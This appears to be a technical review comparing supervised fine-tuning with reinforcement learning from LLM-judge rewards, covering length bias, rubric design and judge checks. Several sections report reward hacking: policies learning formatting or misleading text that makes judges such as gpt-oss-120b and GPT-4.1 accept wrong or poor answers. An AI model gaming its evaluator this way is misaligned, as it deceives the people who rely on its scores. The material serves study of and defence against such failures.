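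$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\ell - 1| \le 0.2 \\ \exp\left(-5 \cdot \dfrac{|\ell - 1| - 0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer within 20% of the reference length earns the full point, and one that is 50% longer earns about 0.15.

The Instruct models in the table have had instruction training, unlike the base models. Olmo 3 7B Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reference answers average 97 tokens.

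| Starting model | Method | Score before | Score after | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | SFT | 32.00 | 33.11 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT | 35.54 | 35.20 | 88 |
| Olmo 3 7B base | SFT | 24.91 | 26.13 | 88 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | SFT | 29.70 | 28.47 | 85 |
| Qwen3-8B Instruct | SFT | 35.34 | 32.45 | 84 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SFT | 30.23 | 22.07 | 74 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | GRPO | 30.29 | 43.52 | 98 |
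| Qwen3-8B Instruct | GRPO | 38.52 | 48.62 | 97 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | GRPO | 27.30 | 37.89 | 92 |

SFT barely helped the base models and made all three Instruct models worse, while GRPO added 10 to 13 points. GRPO also raised the average on 12 general benchmarks, by about one point at most. Chang and colleagues suggest that SFT did poorly because it trains the model to imitate a single text per goal, although many other procedures would also work.

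### How much of the score comes from length

All six SFT models wrote shorter answers than the references, which is not quite what the loss predicts. One possible reason is that models without a reasoning step always chose the most probable token in the test, and text generated that way can be shorter than a typical example.

Shorter answers tend to score lower with this judge. Chang and colleagues fitted a regression to the answers of seven models, controlling for topic and the number of steps and resources. The odds of passing were 1.5% higher for each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference. An answer ten points longer therefore had about 16% higher odds of passing, even though the prompt asked every model to be concise.

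This is enough to explain much of the damage that SFT appeared to do. Olmo 3 7B Instruct's answers shrank from 102 tokens to 74, a loss of 28 points relative to the reference. At the model's own odds ratio of 1.012 per point, the shorter answers alone would lower its score from 30.2 to about 23.7, close to the 22.1 that Chang and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B Instruct gives 30.1, lower than its actual 32.5. These figures are rough because they treat a correlation across answers as the effect of shortening an answer. Some of the shorter answers may instead have failed because they left out a necessary temperature or waiting time.

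Chang and colleagues also ran GRPO without the length reward, in what they call preliminary runs.

| Model | Length reward | Score | Average tokens | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | Yes | 43.52 | 98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | No | 54.41 | 130 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B Instruct | Yes | 48.62 | 97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B Instruct | No | 67.00 | 149 | 1.53 |

Without the length reward, the 8-billion-parameter model almost matched GPT 5, which scored 67.99 on this test. The model's score is hard to believe as a measure of how good its instructions were. Adding the regression's estimate of the effect of the extra length to the scores from the runs with the length reward gives predictions of 55.7 and 67.6, within about a point of the actual scores without it. The extra gain is therefore about what length alone would bring from this judge. Some of the added words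 may have been useful, but in early experiments Chang and colleagues found that rewriting a procedure at greater length could raise its score even when they tried to add no information.

The gains in the main runs are more credible because those answers stayed close to the reference length. Chang and colleagues also had two other models rescore the answers.

| Model | Gain, training judge | Gain, GPT 5 | Gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
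|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | +13.23 | +9.15 | +9.17 |
| Qwen3-8B Instruct | +10.10 | +8.76 | +8.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +10.58 | +11.09 | +6.77 |

Gemini is a more independent check than GPT 5, because the training judge learned from GPT 5's verdicts. When Gemini scores the answers, 64% to 80% of the gain remains. The rest may come from a closer fit to the way the training judge in particular scores answers. However, Gemini also passed fewer answers overall, so its point gains are hard to compare with those from the other judges.

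### Differences besides the training method

The apparent clear win for reinforcement learning in the results table may not come from the method alone, because SFT and GRPO learned from different material. SFT learned from web pages that GPT-4.1 had rewritten, while GRPO learned from the policy's own text. Unlike SFT, GRPO also trained directly on the test's criterion, with the test's judge, and had a separate reward for staying near the reference length.

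SFT and GRPO also had different starting points. For Olmo, SFT began from the Instruct model and GRPO from the Think model. Qwen3-8B scored 35.34 before SFT but 38.52 before GRPO, apparently because the second score was measured in the model's reasoning mode.

In the experiment, training against this judge raised the judged quality of how-to answers far more than imitating web procedures did. Testing whether GRPO itself caused the larger gain would require giving SFT the same starting model, prompts and judge.

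### Fine-tuning on the policy's own best answers

The missing control is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer uses the best ones as examples for SFT. If GRPO still does better with the same number of judged answers, its advantage must come from how it uses the scores.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers selected by a judge would not remove the judge's bias towards a particular form, such as longer answers. If the model writes eight answers per prompt and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best answer will score about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, on average. If the correlation between score and length is 0.3, and lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the selected answers will be about 21 tokens longer than average. One round of SFT moves the model towards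 that length and then ends, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the updated model, so its answers can keep getting longer.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using a program instead of a judge to check answers. Qwen3-4B-Base had to filter and transform a range of integers, then report a number such as a count or a median. For rejection sampling, the base model answered each of 100 prompts 192 times, giving 19,200 answers, and Chaudhry fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO also sampled 19,200 answers over 300 steps, eight per prompt at a time. Chaudhry tuned the fine-tuning method with 27 trial runs but used a published recipe for GRPO without tuning it. A curated set contained only the 73 prompts that the base model had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

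The table shows the percentage of 300 test problems solved when the model always picks its most probable token, averaged over three runs per method. The base model solved 67.3%.

| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The comparison on curated prompts gives GRPO a slight advantage, because rejection sampling had only the 14,016 answers to those prompts. The differences between the methods are nearly as large where both had the same number of answers.

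GRPO may do better for several reasons. It learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and it samples from the current policy throughout training. It also gives less weight to easy prompts, since a group in which every answer is correct contributes nothing. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that Chaudhry kept from the mixed set for fine-tuning belonged to hard prompts, but restricting fine-tuning to the curated prompts did not help. Three rounds of rejection sampling, in which the updated model generated new answers after the first round, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Chaudhry cites earlier studies by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current policy performed almost as well as GRPO. How often the policy generates new examples may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

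*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closest to running this control with an LLM judge. It describes software agents (language models that carry out programming tasks over many steps) fine-tuned on runs selected by a rubric-based judge. The agents did better on test tasks, but the paper leaves reinforcement learning with the same judge to future work. There still seems to be no comparison of the two methods on a small model with an ordinary LLM judge.

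Chaudhry's result may not carry over to that case. The checker was exact, so GRPO only trained against answers that were wrong or had reached the token limit. A judge also gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, and GRPO would train on those differences too. If the judge is biased, the more efficient method could learn the bias faster.

### SFT baselines in other studies

Gunjal and colleagues included an SFT baseline in a smaller experiment with about 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench. They tested the models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

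| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a prompt-specific rubric, drafted with a reference | 35.9% |

Reinforcement learning with a plain score from the judge beat SFT by 3.5 points, and giving the judge better information added up to 12 more. Perhaps the fairer comparison is between SFT and reinforcement learning with a judge that saw a reference answer, since both use existing good answers. Reinforcement learning won that comparison by 11.3 points, though the SFT model was again graded on criteria it had not been trained on.

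*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is less helpful on SFT because it describes an SFT setup with two passes through the data but has no row for it in the main results. Its reinforcement learning runs do show how a strong judge can affect a small model. Feng, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 80 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. In one condition, GPT-5 compared every answer with a reference and marked it from 0 to 10. In another, the RLAR system chose a scorer for each prompt, either a specialised reward model or a program written for the purpose. The table gives the average score over all tests, with the average output length in tokens in brackets.

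| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.8 (153) | 29.1 (1,064) |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 (203) | 45.9 (1,462) |
| RLAR | 41.7 (142) | 47.2 (986) |

With GPT-5 as the judge and no length penalty, outputs grew by a third or more from those of the starting models. Feng and colleagues report a 30% difference in length from models trained with partly rule-based rewards, but their averages give a difference of 43% to 48% from RLAR. Training with GPT-5 as the judge gave the best conversation scores, though GPT-5 also did the grading. The same training lowered Llama's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

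Three of the learned reward models each reduced Qwen3-8B's score on grade-school mathematics to zero, because Qwen3-8B stopped using the answer marker that this test required and put every answer in the box required by the other mathematics test. SFT on correctly formatted examples would at least have shown it both conventions.

SFT does much better when the goal concerns the form of an answer, such as its length. In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write answers of a requested length. They measured the length of each existing answer and added a sentence to its prompt asking for exactly that length. Before training, the model missed the target by 108% on average. One pass of SFT through 128,000 examples reduced the error to 7.61%, and three passes to 6.05%.

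Further training from that point had mixed results. PPO, with a reward based on the squared difference from the target, increased the error slightly, to 7.16%. ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with a term that makes a rejected answer less likely, reduced it to 3.12%. This comparison is weak evidence against PPO, which had only 8,000 samples while ORPO had 32,000. The results are much stronger evidence that SFT can be enough when a developer can measure the desired form and label examples with it automatically. However, the models didn't generalise to word-count targets, which were not among the four length measures used in training.

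Schenke and Baumann also trained a second model in the same way, but on Llama's own answers instead of ChatGPT's. It followed length targets somewhat less closely than the first. Its answers remained as similar in meaning to the reference answers as the untrained model's, whereas the first model's answers had moved towards ChatGPT's. Developers who want to change one aspect of form and nothing else therefore have good reason to train on the model's own answers.

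### Style and ability

Chang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that SFT mainly shapes surface behaviour, while reinforcement learning amplifies abilities a model acquired in pre-training. To test this, they took versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pre-training and gave each the same SFT followed by the same reinforcement learning. SFT added between 3.39 and 5.36 points to every version. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the version saved a tenth of the way through pre-training and 20.33 to the final one. If reinforcement learning had mostly taught the expected format, the early version should have gained about as much as the final one.

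The early version's higher failure rate probably isn't enough to explain why it gained less from reinforcement learning, even though a weaker model produces more groups with no good answer to reinforce. Before any further training, the early version passed 16.0% of the test and the final version 21.6%. If every prompt were equally hard, about 75% of the early version's groups of eight would contain both passes and failures, compared with 86% of the final version's. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which lowers both figures, but the final version's gain was nearly six times the early version's.

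Chang and colleagues' other test points less clearly in the same direction. They reasoned that a gain in format should carry over to every topic, whichever topics the model was trained on. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on science procedures, its overall score rose by 9.41 points, compared with 10.10 for training on all topics. Training only on food procedures added 5.55 points. By their reasoning, the science result looks rather like a gain in format. It could also reflect a general habit of including quantities and waiting times, which is useful in any topic and hard to classify as either style or ability.

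Chaudhry's experiment separates the two more clearly. Rejection sampling left accuracy almost unchanged when the model always picked the most probable token. When the model picked tokens partly by chance, accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, and more of its answers ended with an explicit result. That fits the claim about SFT. But GRPO with a reward only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised this sampled accuracy to 60.3%, so reinforcement learning can also produce a gain that may come entirely from format. GRPO with a reward for correctness raised it to between 70% and 77%.

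Even the larger gain came from making the model reliable on problems that it previously solved only occasionally. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models solved about 96%, so training did not make new problems solvable. Whether greater reliability counts as improved ability depends partly on the definition, but it does make a single answer from the model more likely to be correct.

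Other results don't fit a simple division in which SFT teaches style and reinforcement learning teaches content. The software agents in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* improved on test tasks through fine-tuning alone, and the policies that Wang and colleagues trained with CHERRL learned self-praise through reinforcement learning. The length of Qwen3-8B's how-to answers depended on whether the reward included a term for length. The division is more accurate for SFT on other people's texts, where much of what the model learns is how those texts look. When a judge or checker selects the examples, SFT can improve content as well, and reinforcement learning will change style whenever style affects the reward.

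### When to use each method, and what it costs

SFT is the better choice when the desired form is known and examples can show it, as with a length target or a fixed answer marker. Of the two methods, only SFT can help when the policy never produces an acceptable answer. If a model already follows instructions, SFT on examples shorter than its usual answers is likely to make its answers shorter, so it helps to check the length of the examples first.

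The case for a judge reward is strongest when the policy sometimes gives a good answer, many different answers would be acceptable, and the judge can tell good from bad. Training does not require many prompts. Rao and Callison-Burch used about 320 for their $12 run, although the average training score peaked in the third of five passes and then declined.

For a base model, SFT followed by reinforcement learning makes sense. In the Olmo experiment, Chang and colleagues found that the combination did better than reinforcement learning alone. They found no benefit from additional SFT on models that already had instruction training.

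The resources needed for a judge vary widely. Feng and colleagues report about 120 million API tokens and more than 288 GPU hours for 80 steps with GPT-5 as judge. RLAR needed 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours. Chang and colleagues spent about $15 on using GPT-5 to judge 7,000 short answers. At that price, judging the 32,000 answers in one of their training runs (again assuming one batch per step) would cost about $70. To train their own judge, they requested each GPT-5 verdict twice, for a total of at least 146,000. Those verdicts would cost upwards of $300, so training a judge is worthwhile only over several runs, or if a fixed judge is valuable for other reasons. SFT needs no judge, but producing its examples also costs money. Extracting all the procedures cost $5,717, though the judge needed them too, as references.

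Rejection sampling lets a developer reuse sampled answers across training runs. In Chaudhry's experiment, all the single-round fine-tuning runs used one set of answers, whereas each GRPO run had to generate its own. If the judge is billed per token, a developer could pay for the scores once and reuse them. The developer could also compare the selected answers with the rejected ones before training and, if the selected ones are, say, 20% longer, choose again from answers of similar length.

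## Choosing the judge and turning its verdict into a reward

A developer using a judge reward must decide what to ask the judge. A judge asked for a mark out of ten has much more room to reward length or headings than one asked whether the answer states a particular fact. Most judge rewards use one of four kinds of verdict.

| Verdict | What the judge receives | Reward | Form bias it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
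| Overall score | Prompt and answer | The mark, rescaled | Anything that makes an answer look thorough, such as length or headings |
| Comparison | Prompt and two answers | Share of comparisons won | The same, with even a narrow preference counting as a full win |
| Reference check | Prompt, answer and a known good answer | Pass or fail, or a mark for agreement | Resemblance to the reference in length and wording |
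| Rubric | Prompt, answer and a list of criteria | Weighted share of the criteria met | Extra material that meets more criteria |

The last column is a prediction from how each reward works. A particular judge may not have the bias, or may have others.

### Overall scores and comparisons

An overall score is the cheapest verdict to obtain, because the judge reads each answer once and nobody has to supply a reference or a list of criteria. Whole marks are coarse, though, and good answers often tie. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got a finer score from a scale of 0 to 9 by using the judge's probability $p(x)$ for each mark $x$:

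$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

The reward can be the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4. This finer scale helps if the probabilities track quality. But equally good answers then almost never tie, so a slight preference for length can determine which one gets the higher advantage. If both had received the same whole mark, that preference would have had no effect.

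A comparison spares the judge from keeping to a consistent scale. To get a reward for each answer in a group of $G$, Liu and colleagues had the judge compare it with every other answer and took the share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

Suppose four answers are equally good and the judge always slightly prefers the longer of two. Their rewards, from shortest to longest, are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and they would be the same if the preference were strong. Leaving out GRPO's division by the spread therefore doesn't help. The judge's choice can also depend on the order of the two answers, so a careful developer asks twice, reversing the order the second time.

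### Checking against a reference answer

A reference answer supplies facts that the judge may lack and shows roughly how long a good answer is. How much it helps depends on how the two answers are compared. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on general requests, using four different rewards. Three compared the answer with a reference: ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences; BERTScore, which compares meaning word by word; and PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter scorer trained on 19,000 ratings of answers beside their references. PrefBERT does the same job as an LLM judge but is not one, because it takes no instructions and outputs only a number. The fourth reward came from a 3-billion-parameter reward model that was given no reference. GPT-4 then scored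 each trained model's answers from 1 to 5.

| Reward | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model without a reference | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Rewarding surface similarity to a reference made both models worse. PrefBERT and the reward model performed about equally, but human evaluators found that the policies trained with the reward model tended to be long-winded, which Li and colleagues think inflated GPT-4's marks. One of their examples shows how the reward model could encourage long answers. For a prompt that asked for 66 words, it scored a 688-word answer 0.37 and a 58-word answer 0.22. PrefBERT scored them 0.45 and 0.82, and people rated them 1 and 4 out of 5.

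A reference does not rule out a length bias, as the how-to judge of Chang and colleagues showed.

### The rubric formula

A rubric splits the verdict into questions that the judge can answer with yes or no. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. A common form of the reward divides the points awarded by the most that an answer could earn:

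$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here is a rubric with three criteria for the question about the boiling point of water at sea level.

| Answer | States 100 °C (+6) | Mentions altitude (+2) | Makes a false claim (−4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100 °C." | Yes | No | No | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Adds that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | Yes | Yes | No | 8/8 = 1.00 |
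| Adds that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4/8 = 0.50 |

The negative criterion puts the wrong answer last only if the judge detects the error. Otherwise, the wrong answer scores 1.00, which is higher than the bare answer's score. The criterion on altitude rewards an extra sentence whether or not it is useful to the reader, and a rubric with many such criteria rewards many extra sentences.

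Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, allow no negative weights, on the grounds that any fault can be reworded as a merit. Under this rule, "Makes no false claim" would be worth +4, and the three answers would earn 10/12, 12/12 and 8/12. Standard GRPO cancels the resulting shift and rescaling of the rewards, but under Dr. GRPO the gaps between answers shrink by a third. An empty answer would also earn 4/12 because it contains no false claims.

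### How a rubric can grow

Shen and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4o drafts from the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, their program prompts for two narrower ones. It discards proposed criteria that overlap with or contradict existing ones, or that favour a weak model's answers (Llama3-8B) over a strong model's (GPT-4o). It stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, a test using pairs of answers to difficult questions, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

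The extra criteria can change what the rubric rewards. One prompt was to write a sales email about website speed, as short as possible. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a 100-word limit, and the final one had 30. Only one of the 30 covered brevity, and it no longer set a word limit. Others rewarded an analogy, a case study, statistics, an account of the technology, and bullet points or bold headings. An email that met most of these criteria could hardly be short. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can go wrong where people prefer brevity or caution, because it assumes that the stronger model's answer is better.

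They also adjust the weights to reduce double counting of overlapping criteria. If $\Sigma$ holds the covariances between the criteria's verdicts, the weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For example, if three criteria have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, the correlated two get a weight of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. The pair then counts for about 1.5 times as much as the third criterion instead of twice as much. In the email rubric, this weighting would reduce the joint influence of the two criteria about search rankings that got past the overlap filter, but it would do little about 20 unrelated requests for more material.

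### Rubric rewards compared with a judge's direct verdict

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The judge was always gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the baseline it judged the answers without a rubric ("direct preference judgment"), and in the other conditions it checked them against rubric criteria. The table gives overall scores on BiGGen Bench, which covers general assistant tasks, and on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult subset of HealthBench's clinical conversations.

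| Reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B, BiGGen | Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Rubric from one draft | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| Refined rubric, equal weights | 81.3 | 60.1 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Refined rubric, adjusted weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

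The best rubric beat the direct verdict by 4 to 5 points in every column. A single-draft rubric beat it by only 2 to 3 points on the clinical test and by less than 1 point on general tasks, so a developer who uses a model's first checklist unrevised should expect only part of the gain. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that prompt-specific rubrics beat plain marks.

Both tests grade with rubrics, which probably favours policies that learned to satisfy rubrics. The results also omit answer lengths, so some of the gain could come from longer answers that cover more criteria.

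The reward curves in the paper are less informative than the test scores. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by up to 160% with refined rubrics and by 10 to 20% with simpler ones, but a rubric with many hard criteria gives a lower starting average, which leaves more room for a rise. If the maximum reward is 1, an average of 0.3 can more than triple, while an average of 0.7 can grow by at most 43%.

### Judges that reason before they score

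Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes longer but usually makes their verdicts agree more with those of a stronger judge. Liu and colleagues tested whether these judges also provide better rewards for training. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of their scoring error.

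Each finished judge supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

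Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the late rise came about because the policy had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b rather than to answer well. Rewording the judge's instructions did not stop this. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard. A policy trained on comparisons by a reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even with the benchmark's adjustment for style.

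A judge's agreement with the standard did not predict these outcomes. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
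| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated | 85.94 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning imitated | 89.34 | Became very high |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it still ended badly. Two reasoning judges had almost identical agreement but opposite results. The difference between them was that only one had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

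Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning judges are more effective, provided they can learn from the reasoning of the standard, gpt-oss-120b. Another possible explanation is that a judge that closely imitates gpt-oss-120b also acquires its weaknesses, so answers that mislead the judge mislead gpt-oss-120b as well. The non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b did not share, so it could detect when they were exploited. If this explanation is right, both kinds of judge failed, but the failure was easier to see with the non-reasoning judges. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because the researchers' own reading was its only measure of quality that did not depend on language models.

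Most developers would use a reasoning model as the judge without first training it on another judge's verdicts. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3 this way, the policies trained with its rewards improved very little.

### Judge size and gradient regularization

A small policy can exploit a small judge even when the judge is given the right answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the problem, the true answer and the policy's full response, and rated the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, the policies soon learned formatting that caused the judge to misgrade responses. The judge's ratings rose sharply while accuracy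 on test problems collapsed.

Gradient regularization is the remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose. Instead of penalising distance from the starting model, as a KL penalty does, it penalises steepness. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, training maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is large where a tiny change in the model would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that true quality varies gradually between similar answers, so an abrupt jump in the judge's score is probably an error, and a policy that stays away from steep places stays where the judge is more accurate. Their proof applies to continuous actions with a normal distribution, which text is not, so the case for language models depends on experiments.

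In practice, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in its direction, computes the gradient again on the same answers and uses the difference between the two gradients to estimate the penalty's effect. In one set of runs this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

| Reward | 0.5B policy, problems solved | 1.5B policy, problems solved |
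|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks the answer, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The results for the trained 0.5B policies are averages over three runs. The starting figure of 3.0% probably reflects an unfamiliar answer format as much as poor arithmetic, so part of every gain in that column may come from learning the format. The 1.5B result is clearer. Training against the judge without a penalty destroyed nearly all of that policy's ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularization prevented most of that loss, though training against an ordinary program that checked the answer still worked better. Ackermann and colleagues also found that a weaker judge with gradient regularization brought the 0.5B policy to the same accuracy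 as a stronger judge without it.

It is less clear that the method would help against a mild form bias. If a judge scores longer answers slightly higher, the reward rises gradually with length and has no sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could even favour a region where the judge's scores are flat but wrong.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

In October 2026, Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tested whether the speed at which a policy learns to fool its judge depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, or on the judge's own ability. A weak judge should be adequate for a very small model only if the gap is what matters. The study used 12 pairings of Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a GSM8K problem and a solution, without the true answer,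 and classified the solution as correct or incorrect.

Wang measured a judge's ability by the probability that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang counted an answer as accepted if it scored above a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed before training. These results are for the 0.5B policy, which solved 33% of test problems at the start.

| Judge | Ability before training | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
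|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family of models, the larger judge accepted fewer of the policy's wrong answers. Across all 12 pairings, more capable judges also ended up accepting fewer (rank correlation −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). But parameter count predicts this poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

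The evidence on speed is weaker. In a comparison Wang specified in advance, the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge faced a larger lead than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, yet it fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. This contradicts the idea that the lead determines how soon a policy fools its judge. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, for either speed or depth. The study also covers only one task, and all its judges answered without reasoning. According to the paper's disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

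None of the 12 pairings produced a detectable gain in accuracy on test problems. When Wang rewarded correctness directly, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so that policy had failed to improve because of the judge's rewards. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even when rewarded directly for correctness.

### Checks before training

The obvious test of a judge is how often it agrees with people, and it is worth running that test with the exact instructions and rubrics that training will use. In Shen and colleagues' tests on 10,200 pairs of answers ranked by people, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 67.1% of the time without a rubric. Rubrics drafted from the prompt alone lowered this to 55.2%, while the team's refined rubrics raised it to 73.7%.

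A judge's overall agreement with people can hide a bias toward form, such as length or layout. If people preferred the longer answer in 65% of pairs, a program that always picks the longer one agrees with them 65% of the time. The judge's agreement on pairs where people chose the shorter answer is more informative. In a set of 200 pairs, only 70 would be of this kind, and an agreement of 80% on them is uncertain by about 9 points either way. A more direct test for headings and bullets is to rewrite the same answer in another layout (see the section on layout and wording).

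The judge's false acceptance rate needs to be measured separately, on wrong answers that the policy itself has written. A rate that looks tolerable can still do damage when the policy is weak. At the start of Wang's runs with the 3B judge, about 24 of every 100 answers from the 0.5B policy were right. The judge would accept roughly 19 of those and 20 of the 76 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The rate also needs to be measured again during training, because in these runs it later rose from 27% to 86%.

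Truncated answers belong in this test. The smallest judge in Wang's study, Qwen3-0.6B, accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off at the token limit.

Some verdicts contain no usable score because the judge never stops writing or repeats itself. Liu and colleagues saw this in 5 to 10% of cases with reasoning judges trained only with SFT, and in under 1% after reinforcement learning. At a rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight answers have at least one unusable verdict. If the software records that verdict as a zero and the other seven answers get 0.7, the affected answer receives an advantage of −2.47 because of the judge's failure. When long answers cause more of these failures, the policy also learns to write shorter ones. Running the judge again or leaving the answer out of the group avoids both problems.

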